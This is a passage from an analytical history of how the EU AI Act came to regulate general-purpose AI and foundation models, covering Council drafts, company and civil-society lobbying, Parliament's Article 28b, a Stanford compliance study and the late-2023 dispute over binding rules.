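Article 4c of France's text exempted any provider that explicitly and in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI could therefore have banned the use of its models for recruitment in its terms of use, and the ten-person firm would have had to find another model or bear the whole burden of compliance itself. A separate clause exempted small and medium-sized developers altogether.

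The institute welcomed the change. In the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*, under the heading "France backs major FLI position", Jones (2022) wrote that the institute had advocated it since the Commission published its proposal. Jones also reported that, just before the French draft appeared, the institute had held a workshop for parliamentary assistants with Lilian Edwards, a law professor working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

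Two weeks after the draft, the institute's Risto Uuk and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties were still arguing against the Slovenian version. In *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, an opinion piece for the news site Euractiv, they wrote that it failed to address the harms general-purpose AI systems cause (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022). They had reason to keep pressing, because governments had not yet agreed on the French text. At a meeting on 17 May, some welcomed it, but others said that the regulation should not cover general-purpose AI at all, according to the minutes that Schyns obtained. By then the Commission had changed its mind and supported including general-purpose AI.

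### The companies' case

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the risk comes from particular uses of a general-purpose system, not from the system itself. They said the company that chooses a use knows who will be affected and what could go wrong, while the developer often doesn't. Requiring the developer to manage the risks of every possible use would, they argued, be impractical and would burden a technology that people mostly use for harmless things. On this view, the original proposal was right to place responsibility on the company that chooses the use.

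At a Google-sponsored conference in April 2022, Marian Croak, a vice president at the company, opposed applying the high-risk rules to general-purpose models. In July, Google wrote privately to the Commission that such systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the requirements on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft said in an open letter to the Czech presidency, which followed the French, that it saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a company could not comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose.

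Perrigo (2023), in the *Time* article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, disclosed a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, though customers could use its capabilities for high-risk purposes. It also described its own safeguards, such as releasing a product with tight restrictions at first and slowly adding features.

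OpenAI told *Time* that it had given policymakers an overview of its approach at their request. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now read the paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate", the International Business Times reported. The paper supports both descriptions, because it explains OpenAI's safety practices and argues that they make binding duties for the developer less necessary.

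Trade associations and the US government repeated the argument that autumn. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, complained that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The US government sent the Czech presidency a non-paper, an unofficial position document. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes its warning that developers "may have limited visibility" of how customers later use their systems. DigitalEurope, which represents technology companies, wanted to let businesses divide responsibilities by contract. That would have helped a large customer more than the ten-person recruitment firm, which has to take the terms it is offered.

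The companies' argument is strongest on human oversight, because OpenAI cannot decide which employee at a Belgian bakery should review a ranking of job applicants, or when. The argument is much weaker on training data, which only the developer can inspect and document. France's draft had drawn roughly the same line, applying the rules on data to developers but not the rule on human oversight. Microsoft's claim that a developer could not comply with any of the requirements went too far, because a company can test a model's resistance to cyberattacks without knowing who will use it.

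Another objection concerned open-source software. Brookings (2022), an American think tank, called the Council's plan to cover open-source general-purpose systems unusual and harmful. The institute's proposals did not exempt such systems either, and relied on the argument that large companies have the money and staff to comply, which does not apply to volunteer projects.

Both sides also claimed to speak for small companies. In September 2022 BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft helped to found, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the new rules because they would hold back developers "large and small". The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because exempting the large developers would shift the work to their smaller customers. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors included Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter, but said its positions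 came from consulting its startup members, many of whom the rules would cover. The French draft had already exempted small developers, which weakened BSA's argument on their behalf, but it didn't help the larger number of small firms that build on other companies' models.

### What the lobbying record can prove

Schyns based the report on documents released under freedom of information rules, public data and interviews with about a dozen insiders. The report is good evidence of what the companies asked for, because it reproduces parts of the documents. But it also reflects the views of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, and Schyns accuses "Big Tech" of "covert defanging" in the subtitle. Some of the lobbying was hidden, but Croak spoke at a conference and Microsoft wrote an open letter.

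The report also counted meetings. By mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament had declared 1,012 meetings with lobbyists on AI:

| Type of organization | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 391 | 39% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% |
| Public bodies and governments | 154 | 15% |
| Civil society | 130 | 13% |
| Universities, think tanks and research institutes | 127 | 13% |
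| Unspecified | 36 | 4% |

Google had the most meetings, with 28. The European consumer organization BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14. The Future of Life Institute was not among the ten most frequent visitors, each of which had at least nine meetings.

The imbalance is real, but the figures are weak evidence about lobbying on general-purpose AI. They cover every subject in the Act, and most members did not have to declare their meetings, nor did any assistants, who do much of the drafting. The figures also come from Parliament, while the texts of 2021 and 2022 came from the Council, whose diplomats do not have to declare any meetings with lobbyists. Schyns concluded that lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect" in the Council, but acknowledged that secrecy made it hard to establish how.

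### The October letter and the Czech compromise

The Czech presidency kept France's articles but changed when they would apply. By September 2022 its draft no longer imposed the high-risk requirements on developers directly, and left the Commission to work out later how they should apply.

The Future of Life Institute replied with an open letter in which ten civil society organizations, including the digital rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, called for duties on developers before release. The letter proposed that developers and deployers share responsibility "according to their level of control, resources and capabilities", as quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). The few companies that built general-purpose systems had enormous computing power and some of the best researchers in the world.

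This was a better reply to Google and Microsoft than a demand to move every duty to the developer. It accepted that deployers control some things, and called for each company to be responsible for what it could control. Ability to pay is a less obvious basis for a legal duty, since a rich company is not necessarily the one that can prevent a harm. In 2022, though, the companies with the most money were mostly the ones that controlled the training data and the model. The letter also brought in groups whose main concern was fundamental rights, so officials could not treat the subject as the cause of one institute worried about extreme risks.

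The letter had no visible effect on the Council. Open Future posted it on 25 October, the day national experts met to discuss the fourth Czech draft, and the final version kept the delay. Ambassadors agreed unanimously on that version on 18 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month, and ministers adopted the text on 6 December.

The adopted text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), required the Commission to adopt implementing acts within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The acts would adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems after a consultation and an impact assessment. Developers would not have to meet these requirements until the acts applied. The Council said this procedure would let member states "keep the final say".

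The Slovenian draft, one of the two Council texts, contained none of the duties the institute wanted for developers.

| What the institute asked for | French draft, May 2022 | Council position, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Define systems by what they are able to do | Changed: by what the provider intends them to do | Same as French draft |
| Cover all general-purpose systems | Partly: only those with possible high-risk uses, with exemptions | Partly: still only those with possible high-risk uses |
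| Full duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Taken up | Postponed, and open to adaptation |
| Other high-risk requirements as far as possible | Mostly taken up, without human oversight or automatic logs | All included in principle, but postponed and open to adaptation |
| Assess foreseeable misuse | Changed: act on significant trends of misuse | Changed: act on any known misuse, in proportion to the risk |
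| Give customers safety information | Taken up | Taken up; Commission may set the details |
| Monitor for new risks and register systems | Taken up | Postponed |
| Independent assessment before release | Ignored: providers check themselves | Ignored: providers check themselves |
| Keep duties on the developer when others adapt its system | Taken up in substance | Taken up in substance, but mostly postponed |

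The Council's wording defined a system as general-purpose if its provider *intended* it to perform generally applicable functions. The institute had focused instead on what a system was able to do, because these systems repeatedly did things that nobody had planned.

Schyns described the postponement as kicking the can down the road. The December text did delay the decision, but it was not weaker in every respect. France had selected certain requirements for developers, while the Czech version started from the full list of high-risk requirements and let the Commission adapt it. The Council of the EU also added fines for breaches by general-purpose providers to its October draft. The final rules could have been stricter than the French draft or much looser, depending on implementing acts that had not yet been written.

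The postponement cannot be attributed to any one lobbyist either. The US non-paper was a response to the September draft, which already included the postponement. Google's July paper came early enough to have influenced the decision, but governments had been divided since May, and the Council often handles disagreements by delaying a decision.

### What the institute could claim

The December text established that developers would have some duties but left most of their content open. It did not specify how a developer should judge the risks of uses it could not foresee, or how the developer's duties would fit with those of a company that modified its model. It put speech recognition systems and the largest language models in one category, with no extra duties for the most capable. In March 2023, *AIA topics General Purpose AI* (Muller, 2023), a policy brief for ALLAI, described proposals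 that still ranged from excluding these systems completely to giving them a separate status. Parliament had not yet adopted its position and was just as divided.

The institute accurately described France as having backed its position. The institute had asked for duties for developers before the French presidency proposed them, and its March paper contained several of the duties that France later adopted. But nothing in these documents shows that France adopted them because of the institute. In its notes, the Council attributes the successive drafts to comments from member states and names no outside group as a source.

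The matching article numbers are weak evidence that the institute influenced the French draft. Both texts used Articles 4a to 4c, but EU drafters routinely label new articles this way, and the contents do not match closely. The institute's Article 4b required an independent assessment, while France's listed the developer's duties and allowed self-assessment. The institute's Article 4c extended responsibility to more companies, while France's released some developers from it. The workshop just before the French draft is also weak evidence, because it was for assistants in Parliament and the draft came from the Council.

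Voss, ALLAI and several governments were raising the same problem, and the institute gave them a worked-out legal text and kept arguing for it while the outcome was uncertain. The published documents don't show whether France would have acted without that help. The institute also asked for independent assessment, which went well beyond what governments were considering, and both the French and the Czech presidencies left developers to do their own checks.

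## Writing duties for foundation models in Parliament, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before EU ministers adopted the Council's position. The Council had put off most of its decisions about general-purpose AI, and Parliament had not yet made any. Its internal market and civil liberties committees were still negotiating their report under two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache.

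By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to Gstrein and colleagues. Volpicelli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that two German members had given speeches in Parliament that ChatGPT had drafted, to show why the technology needed rules. The Future of Life Institute and its allies had spent more than a year explaining why a system without a fixed purpose was a problem for the law, and members could now try one themselves.

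### From the high-risk list to a separate article

The rapporteurs first tried to fit ChatGPT into the structure of the Commission's proposal. In February they suggested listing AI systems that generate complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Right-leaning groups in Parliament were skeptical, according to Motoring.co.za's *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT* (2023), a *Washington Post* reprint.

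On 14 March 2023 the rapporteurs presented a different plan, which would give providers of general-purpose systems duties of their own. Meyer (2023) described it the next day in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*. OpenAI would have to submit GPT-4 to external audits of its performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can understand why a model gives a particular answer). The company would also have to look for bias in its training data and document any risks it could not mitigate.

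Parliament's negotiators rejected the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, as Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported. But 12 members published an open letter on 17 April asking for new rules on powerful general-purpose AI. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that they did so after experts warned that the technology might become "dangerously powerful".

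Negotiations over general-purpose AI then delayed the whole law. Negotiators had planned to confirm a political deal on 19 April but spent the meeting on general-purpose AI, and the committees postponed the vote planned for 26 April. A text that circulated the next day separated foundation models from other general-purpose AI and gave them stricter duties, according to Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023). The political groups reached a deal on 27 April. The committees approved it on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

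Governments had been arguing about general-purpose AI since 2021. According to Briefly's *AI vs EU*, Kris Shrishak told the news agency AFP that when work on the Act began, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had recommended covering systems with a range of uses. Even so, some observers thought Parliament was following a trend. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* warned that politicians might want to rewrite AI laws after every advance that attracted attention, and cited a speech the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave at Parliament in March.

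### What Article 28b required

Parliament put the new duties in Article 28b. It applied to any AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, in the definition that Inside Privacy quotes. According to the European Parliament's adopted text, the provider of such a model had to:

- Identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained.
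- Use only datasets with appropriate governance, which meant examining whether the sources were suitable and checking for bias.
- Achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. Corrigibility means that people can correct or stop a system.
- Make it possible to measure and log the model's consumption of energy and resources, and reduce that consumption once technical standards existed.
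- Write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream providers, and keep the documentation for 10 years.
- Set up a quality management system to ensure and record compliance.
- Register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, train the models with safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training.

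The article had no size threshold and no exception for open-source models. It also covered models that a company offered only as an online service.

For the ten-person firm with a recruitment tool, this was a large improvement on the 2021 proposal. The firm would still have been responsible for its tool, but OpenAI would have had to examine its data for bias and explain how the model worked. Under another amendment, the supplier of a foundation model built directly into a high-risk system would also have had to provide technical access or other help. Parliament also added a ban on enforcing unfair contract terms against small companies, though it did not mention foundation models there.

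Parliament's text required less outside scrutiny than the March plan. It gave involving independent experts as one example of an "appropriate" method, so a provider could choose another. Like the Council, Parliament left out the mandatory independent assessment that the Future of Life Institute wanted.

### How researchers took part

Researchers contributed mostly through briefs, talks and conversations with members' offices. Catelijne Muller, for example, updated ALLAI's brief by the end of March to cover GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The adopted text does not show who proposed each sentence.

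Kai Zenner, who ran MEP Axel Voss's office, helped outsiders follow the talks by writing publicly about Parliament's aim of regulating the whole "value chain", from the developer of a model to the company that uses it. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models later thanked him for making the process more transparent. They also say in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) that they "extensively engaged" with EU legislators in the months after the June vote.

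The term "foundation model" is the clearest trace of research in the text. The Stanford center introduced it in 2021, and Parliament's definition closely follows the center's. The rapporteurs' March plan had used nearly the same definition for general-purpose AI, so they changed the label in April and kept most of the wording. This is good evidence that the drafters used Stanford's concept, but it does not show that Stanford persuaded them to regulate foundation models, since the term was in wide use by then.

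"Corrigibility" is also a term from research on keeping advanced AI under human control. It rarely appeared in European product law, so its presence suggests that someone familiar with AI safety research contributed to the text. But one word is weak evidence, and it could have come from an official's own reading as easily as from a lobbyist's email.

Some groups proposed amendments to Article 28b, but only after Parliament had adopted it in June 2023. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) proposed an extra paragraph. In September, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies the social effects of automated systems, published recommendations from a workshop of academics and civil society organizations. Both papers were written for the coming trilogue, too late to influence the text Parliament had adopted.

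### The AI Now brief: harms that already existed

The best-known intervention before the committee vote was a mid-April policy brief from researchers who mostly distrusted talk of human extinction from AI. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organization, led the brief with five other experts, including Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation. More than 50 people and institutions signed it, according to the institute.

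Kak and her co-authors opposed any exemption for the original developers of general-purpose AI. They argued that the models had already caused a wide range of harms, and that companies further down the supply chain could not fix all of these in their own products. If the law covered only the finished application, a developer could profit from a product while avoiding responsibility for the data and design choices behind it.

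They also wanted to close the Council's loophole for developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. But they preferred the Council's broad definitions because they feared that a law about chatbots would miss other kinds of AI. Kak went further in a statement published by the Mozilla Foundation, calling for Europe to treat general-purpose models as "high risk". Parliament instead wrote a separate, shorter list of duties for foundation models.

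The Future of Life Institute wanted many of the same duties and also opposed the Council's loophole. It was concerned with present harms as well as distant dangers. Brakel and Uuk's paper discussed discrimination and disinformation, and the institute had earlier cited a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told a person to commit suicide (Future of Life Institute, 2022).

Brakel and Uuk put much more weight than AI Now on what models might soon be able to do. They warned that models could help people make chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and that future systems would plan ahead and act on their own. By this reasoning, lawmakers can't decide what to regulate from past harm alone, because the worst accident may be the first of its kind. AI Now's argument didn't depend on any forecast, which made it easier to defend to members who thought such dangers were science fiction.

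The two arguments led to some different remedies. Brakel and Uuk wanted a notified body to assess every general-purpose system. Kak and colleagues warned that narrow evaluations could turn scrutiny into a box-ticking exercise, since researchers still disagreed about how to test these models. The institute also proposed that developers run "know your customer" checks, asking what each customer planned to do and cutting off access if they found a risk. This could stop misuse early, but it would also give the largest AI companies more power over the small firms that depend on them.

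AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023) started from that imbalance of power. It called for regulators to review the contract terms that developers impose, and for Parliament's protection against unfair terms to cover foundation models. It also called for impact assessments for fundamental rights and the environment, and for rights for affected people to complain and get an explanation. The safety groups proposed less on these subjects.

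Benifei preferred the first line of argument. In the plenary debate on 13 June, he presented the law as a response to existing risks, not futuristic ones, and added that warnings about extinction often came from the big technology companies themselves (European Parliament, 2023). Both camps could nevertheless support Article 28b without accepting each other's priorities, because its duty to reduce foreseeable risks applied both to biased hiring tools and to help with making weapons.

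### Stanford's test of the draft

*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), published the day after the vote, was the first attempt to measure companies' compliance with Parliament's text. It identified 22 requirements for foundation model providers and selected the 12 that could be assessed from public information. Three were about data, two about computing resources, four about the model itself and three about how a company released the model.

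They then scored 10 providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum total of 48. Two researchers scored every provider separately, and the whole team settled the differences. The two sets of scores agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance).

BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the research project BigScience, came first with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 had 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 had 25 and Meta's LLaMA had 21, as Tech Brew (2023) reported. Claude from Anthropic, Jurassic-2 from AI21 Labs and Luminous from the German company Aleph Alpha each scored under 10, according to Techzine's *Research*.

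Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. None of the 10 explained which risks it had failed to mitigate and why. Open models tended to do well on data and computing, where EleutherAI got 19 points out of 20. Closed models did better on release, with PaLM 2 getting 11 points out of 12. A company that controls access can watch how customers use its model, but it also has commercial and legal reasons to keep its training data secret.

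Bommasani and colleagues concluded that companies could feasibly comply. A provider that matched the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on every requirement would have reached 42 points, so almost every practice already existed at one of the two companies. A single company might still find it too damaging to adopt them all, because publishing details of its training data might help competitors or invite copyright lawsuits.

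The scores also measured disclosure much more than safety. A company that tested its model carefully and published nothing would have scored badly. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that because providers often did not disclose how well their mitigations worked, "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are". The 10 requirements the team left out included some of the most demanding, so full compliance would have been harder than the scores suggest. The researchers also wrote the scoring rules themselves, for a draft that no court or regulator had interpreted. The scores apply only to the companies and the draft as they were in June 2023.

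Even so, the test, unlike earlier position papers, let supporters of Article 28b argue about particular requirements and companies and answer the claim that nobody could comply.

### The companies' objections

Two weeks later, on 30 June, more than 150 executives published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, opposing Parliament's text. The signatories included the heads of Renault and Siemens (Fortune, 2023), the three founders of the new French AI company Mistral, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

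The executives objected that Parliament would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". OpenAI had made a similar objection in its 2022 paper. The executives expected high compliance costs and liability risks to drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. They also argued that nobody yet knew enough about the real risks of generative AI to write detailed rules. They therefore wanted the law to state broad principles and a specialized EU body to apply them flexibly, in dialogue with business.

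The executives accepted some regulation, including a duty of care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content, and safety tests before release, and wrote that these "must be enforced". Parliament's text already covered much of this. The executives disagreed with Parliament mainly over how much detail to put in the law and who should write the rest.

Many of the signatories ran companies such as Carrefour, Danone and Heineken, which were more likely to buy a model than to build one. Article 28b would have given such companies better information about the models they bought. They could still reasonably worry about taking on a provider's duties themselves, which would happen if they substantially modified a system for a high-risk use.

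In July, Brakel and Uuk answered the argument about competitiveness by writing that computing power, data and talent, not regulation, would decide Europe's place in AI. Their best example was commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. The figures show that a strictly regulated industry can grow, but not that regulation caused the growth or that a young AI company could bear the same costs as an airline.

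Both sides accepted that little was known about the risks. The executives wanted to wait for evidence before setting the rules, while Brakel and Uuk thought the models' unpredictability was a reason for outside checks before release. Waiting spares companies useless paperwork if the risks turn out to be small, but exposes the public to harm if they are large. AlgorithmWatch also objected on democratic grounds that companies' voluntary commitments could not replace rules made by legislators.

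Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, made a more precise criticism. It wanted the full set of duties to apply only to "systemic" foundation models, because smaller developers could less easily afford to comply and would usually do less damage if something went wrong. Bommasani and colleagues had also suggested limiting some added transparency duties to the most influential providers. Article 28b made no such distinction, but the idea became the basis for a two-tier compromise in the autumn.

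### Which duties are in the final Act

By December the Council presidency was describing its compromise as containing "only very limited obligations" along with codes of practice, in a note from the Council of the EU (2023). Parliament had put its requirements directly in the law. The final Act keeps some of them for all providers and others only for models with systemic risk:

| Article 28b, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Who has the duty in the final Act |
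|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Survives for systemic risks | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Govern training data and check for bias | Shrinks to describing the data and any such checks in the technical documentation | All providers, except of open-source models without systemic risk |
| Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility and safety | Gives way to model evaluation and adversarial testing | Providers of models with systemic risk |
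| Ensure cybersecurity | Survives | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Measure and reduce energy use | Shrinks to stating known or estimated energy consumption | All providers, except of open-source models without systemic risk |
| Inform downstream providers | Survives | All providers, except of open-source models without systemic risk |
| Keep documentation for 10 years | Survives in part | EU representatives of providers from outside the EU |
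| Run a quality management system | Disappears | Nobody |
| Register the model in an EU database | Gives way to notifying the Commission, which publishes a list | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Moves to Article 50 | Providers of AI systems |
| Build in safeguards against illegal content | Disappears as a separate duty | Nobody |
| Summarize copyrighted training data | Survives and widens to all training content | All providers, including open-source ones |

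In their comparison of the texts, Bommasani and colleagues count the duty to follow copyright law as the only requirement on providers of ordinary models that goes beyond disclosing information. The AI Now authors wanted every developer to answer for its data and design choices, but the final Act only requires most developers to document them. The duties closest to the safety groups' concerns were weakened less, but they apply to far fewer companies.

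The open-source exception reversed Parliament's position. The negotiators' *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from early December, already included it. The final Act is stricter on fines, setting the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover, whereas Parliament had set it at 2%.

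## Keeping binding rules through the final negotiation, late 2023

Spain took over the Council presidency in July 2023 with two very different texts to reconcile. Parliament wanted Article 28b of its text to impose duties for every foundation model, while the Council had postponed most of its decisions about general-purpose AI. The European elections of June 2024 set the practical deadline. At first the negotiators argued mainly about which models should be subject to the heaviest duties. In November, France, Germany and Italy reopened the question of whether models should be subject to binding duties at all.

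### The Future Society's three tiers

Article 28b applied the same duties to a small research model as to GPT-4, which made it easy to attack as excessive. On 27 September The Future Society proposed keeping strict duties but reserving them for a few companies. Its blueprint, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, had three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Estimated providers | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
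| Generative AI systems | Products that build on general-purpose models | More than 400 | The shortest list |
| Type-I models | General-purpose models behind the cutting edge | About 14 | Part of the full list |
| Type-II models | Cutting-edge general-purpose models | About 10 | The full list |

Six companies had models of both types, so the estimates add up to about 18 model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* put Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon in the top group.

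The Future Society based the tiers on generality, the range of things a model can do, which it thought predicted risk quite well. A model that handles many kinds of tasks can fail or help a criminal in more ways, and its developer can foresee fewer of them. Generality is hard to measure, so the group proposed estimating it from the amount of computing used in training. Developers already track this figure because it drives their costs, and they can predict it before training starts, so a regulator could know in advance which tier a model would enter. The Future Society wanted the EU to keep updating the measure until someone developed a better one.

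The blueprint also distinguished models from the products built on them. People often used "generative AI", "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" interchangeably, so a rule meant for OpenAI could easily have applied to hundreds of companies that had never trained a model.

### The Future of Life Institute and Google object to tiers

The Future of Life Institute wanted a single category covering both general-purpose AI and foundation models. In their July paper for the trilogue, Brakel and Uuk warned that under Parliament's separate category for foundation models, a company could avoid the extra duties by keeping its model out of other companies' products, and that small European firms would then lose access to it. They classed Anthropic's Claude as general-purpose AI but not as a foundation model, because Anthropic offered it only as a finished product at the time.

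This was a good objection to a category based on how a company sells its model, but it applies less to The Future Society's tiers, which are based on what the model can do. A single class also had a drawback, since the institute wanted an independent body to assess every general-purpose system, including those of small developers.

Brakel and Uuk also wanted the trilogue negotiators to put the duties in the law itself, because leaving them to later implementing acts would delay them by years. They asked for an AI Office that developers would have to notify of planned releases. They also asked for vetted researchers to have access to models, similar to the access EU law already gives researchers to online platforms' data.

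By October the Spanish presidency had its own three-tier plan. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones would have more, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German company Aleph Alpha and two other AI firms. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with very many users.

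Google replied with a non-paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which opposed thresholds based on computing, training data or number of users. It gave the example of two models trained with the same amount of computing, where one developer checks the data for bias and keeps testing the model after release, and the other does neither. A computing threshold would treat the two models alike even though they are not equally safe. Google also pointed out that better training methods let smaller models match larger ones, so a fixed threshold would miss some dangerous models.

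Google preferred to judge models by their performance in tests, as regulators judge cars by crash tests instead of inspecting how they are made. It admitted that suitable tests for AI were not yet well established. It therefore wanted the law to state a general aim and a voluntary code to specify which models to cover and what their developers should do. The Commission would write this code with industry and AI experts.

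Google also opposed compulsory external testing. It argued that there were too few qualified testers, that a tester might learn the secrets of several competing companies, and that publishing a model's weaknesses could help attackers. It offered to disclose how it tested its models, but not the results.

Google wanted AI tests to be voluntary. The comparison with crash tests supports that position less than it may seem to, because carmakers must pass crash tests and public authorities approve the cars.

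Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. Google's position in the non-paper was more moderate. It asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems "at scale", and although it preferred no extra tier for models, it would accept one based on performance.

### France, Germany and Italy turn against binding rules

A deal seemed close at the end of October, but at a technical meeting on 10 November, several large countries asked the presidency to withdraw its plan for foundation models. Parliament's representatives left two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reported that Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's adviser, said he would have put the law's chance of passing at "maybe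 0% or 10%" if asked that day.

On 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in the uses of AI, not in the technology, as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had argued since 2022. They rejected a two-tier system and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would work as follows:

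1. Each developer publishes a model card for each foundation model, a document describing what the model can do, its limits, and the results of tests for bias and security. This is the only compulsory step.
2. An AI governance body may write guidelines and check the cards.
3. Companies can report a developer that breaks the code, and the body makes suspected violations public.
4. Nobody faces a penalty at first. If developers repeatedly break the transparency requirements and don't correct the problem, the EU may introduce penalties after a study of what went wrong.

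Under this plan, the ten-person firm with a recruitment tool would have received a model card from OpenAI. The firm would still have had to meet the high-risk rules itself, and OpenAI would have faced no immediate penalty if the card was poor.

Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were the companies most closely associated with the change of position. Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its launch in the spring. That summer it opened an office in Brussels and put Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Emmanuel Macron, in charge of EU relations. Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* credits O with a key role in turning the French government against the rules. Aleph Alpha had just announced a $500 million investment and counted SAP and Bosch among its backers. After French, German and Italian officials met with industry in October,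 Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" of general-purpose AI.

*Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued with O on the social network X, saying that former officeholders should stay out of politics related to their old portfolios.

The two companies clearly had access and a motive, but others lobbied too. Table.Media reported on 17 November that BDI and MEDEF, the main German and French industry federations, had written to the negotiators against two-tier rules. France and Germany also had their own reasons to protect the few European companies trying to compete with OpenAI. The public record does not show how much influence each of these had.

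### How the policy groups answered

Parliament refused the proposal at once. Voss wrote that Parliament could not accept it, and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would need to cover transparency and cybersecurity. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quoted an unnamed parliament official who called the non-paper "a declaration of war". The policy groups therefore had little need to persuade Parliament and wrote mostly to influence the governments.

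The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* answered the non-paper point by point. The institute said that companies such as OpenAI already sell access to their models, so the law can treat models as products. It repeated its argument that a flaw in a model spreads to the products built on it. On codes of conduct, it pointed out that X had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation and the Commission could not stop it. It added that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and many developers already used them, so requiring them would change little.

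The example of X was a good argument against the governments' plan because it showed what happens when a company loses interest in a voluntary promise. The institute exaggerated when it wrote that the three countries wanted to exempt foundation models from regulation "entirely", since their proposal included one compulsory document and possible later penalties.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* concentrated on competition. It argued that the non-paper would let the few companies with the most powerful models regulate themselves, while smaller businesses that built on those models would have to comply with the law. The think tank doubted that this would help Mistral or Aleph Alpha, which were struggling against much larger American rivals. The paper wrongly described Article 28b as a tiered system with more scrutiny for larger models. Parliament's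 text had no such tiers, although the presidency's plan did.

Both groups pointed to the European Digital SME Alliance, which represented 45,000 small businesses and supported rules for models. Its support was valuable because it contradicted the claim that regulating models would hurt European business, though its members may not all have shared its position.

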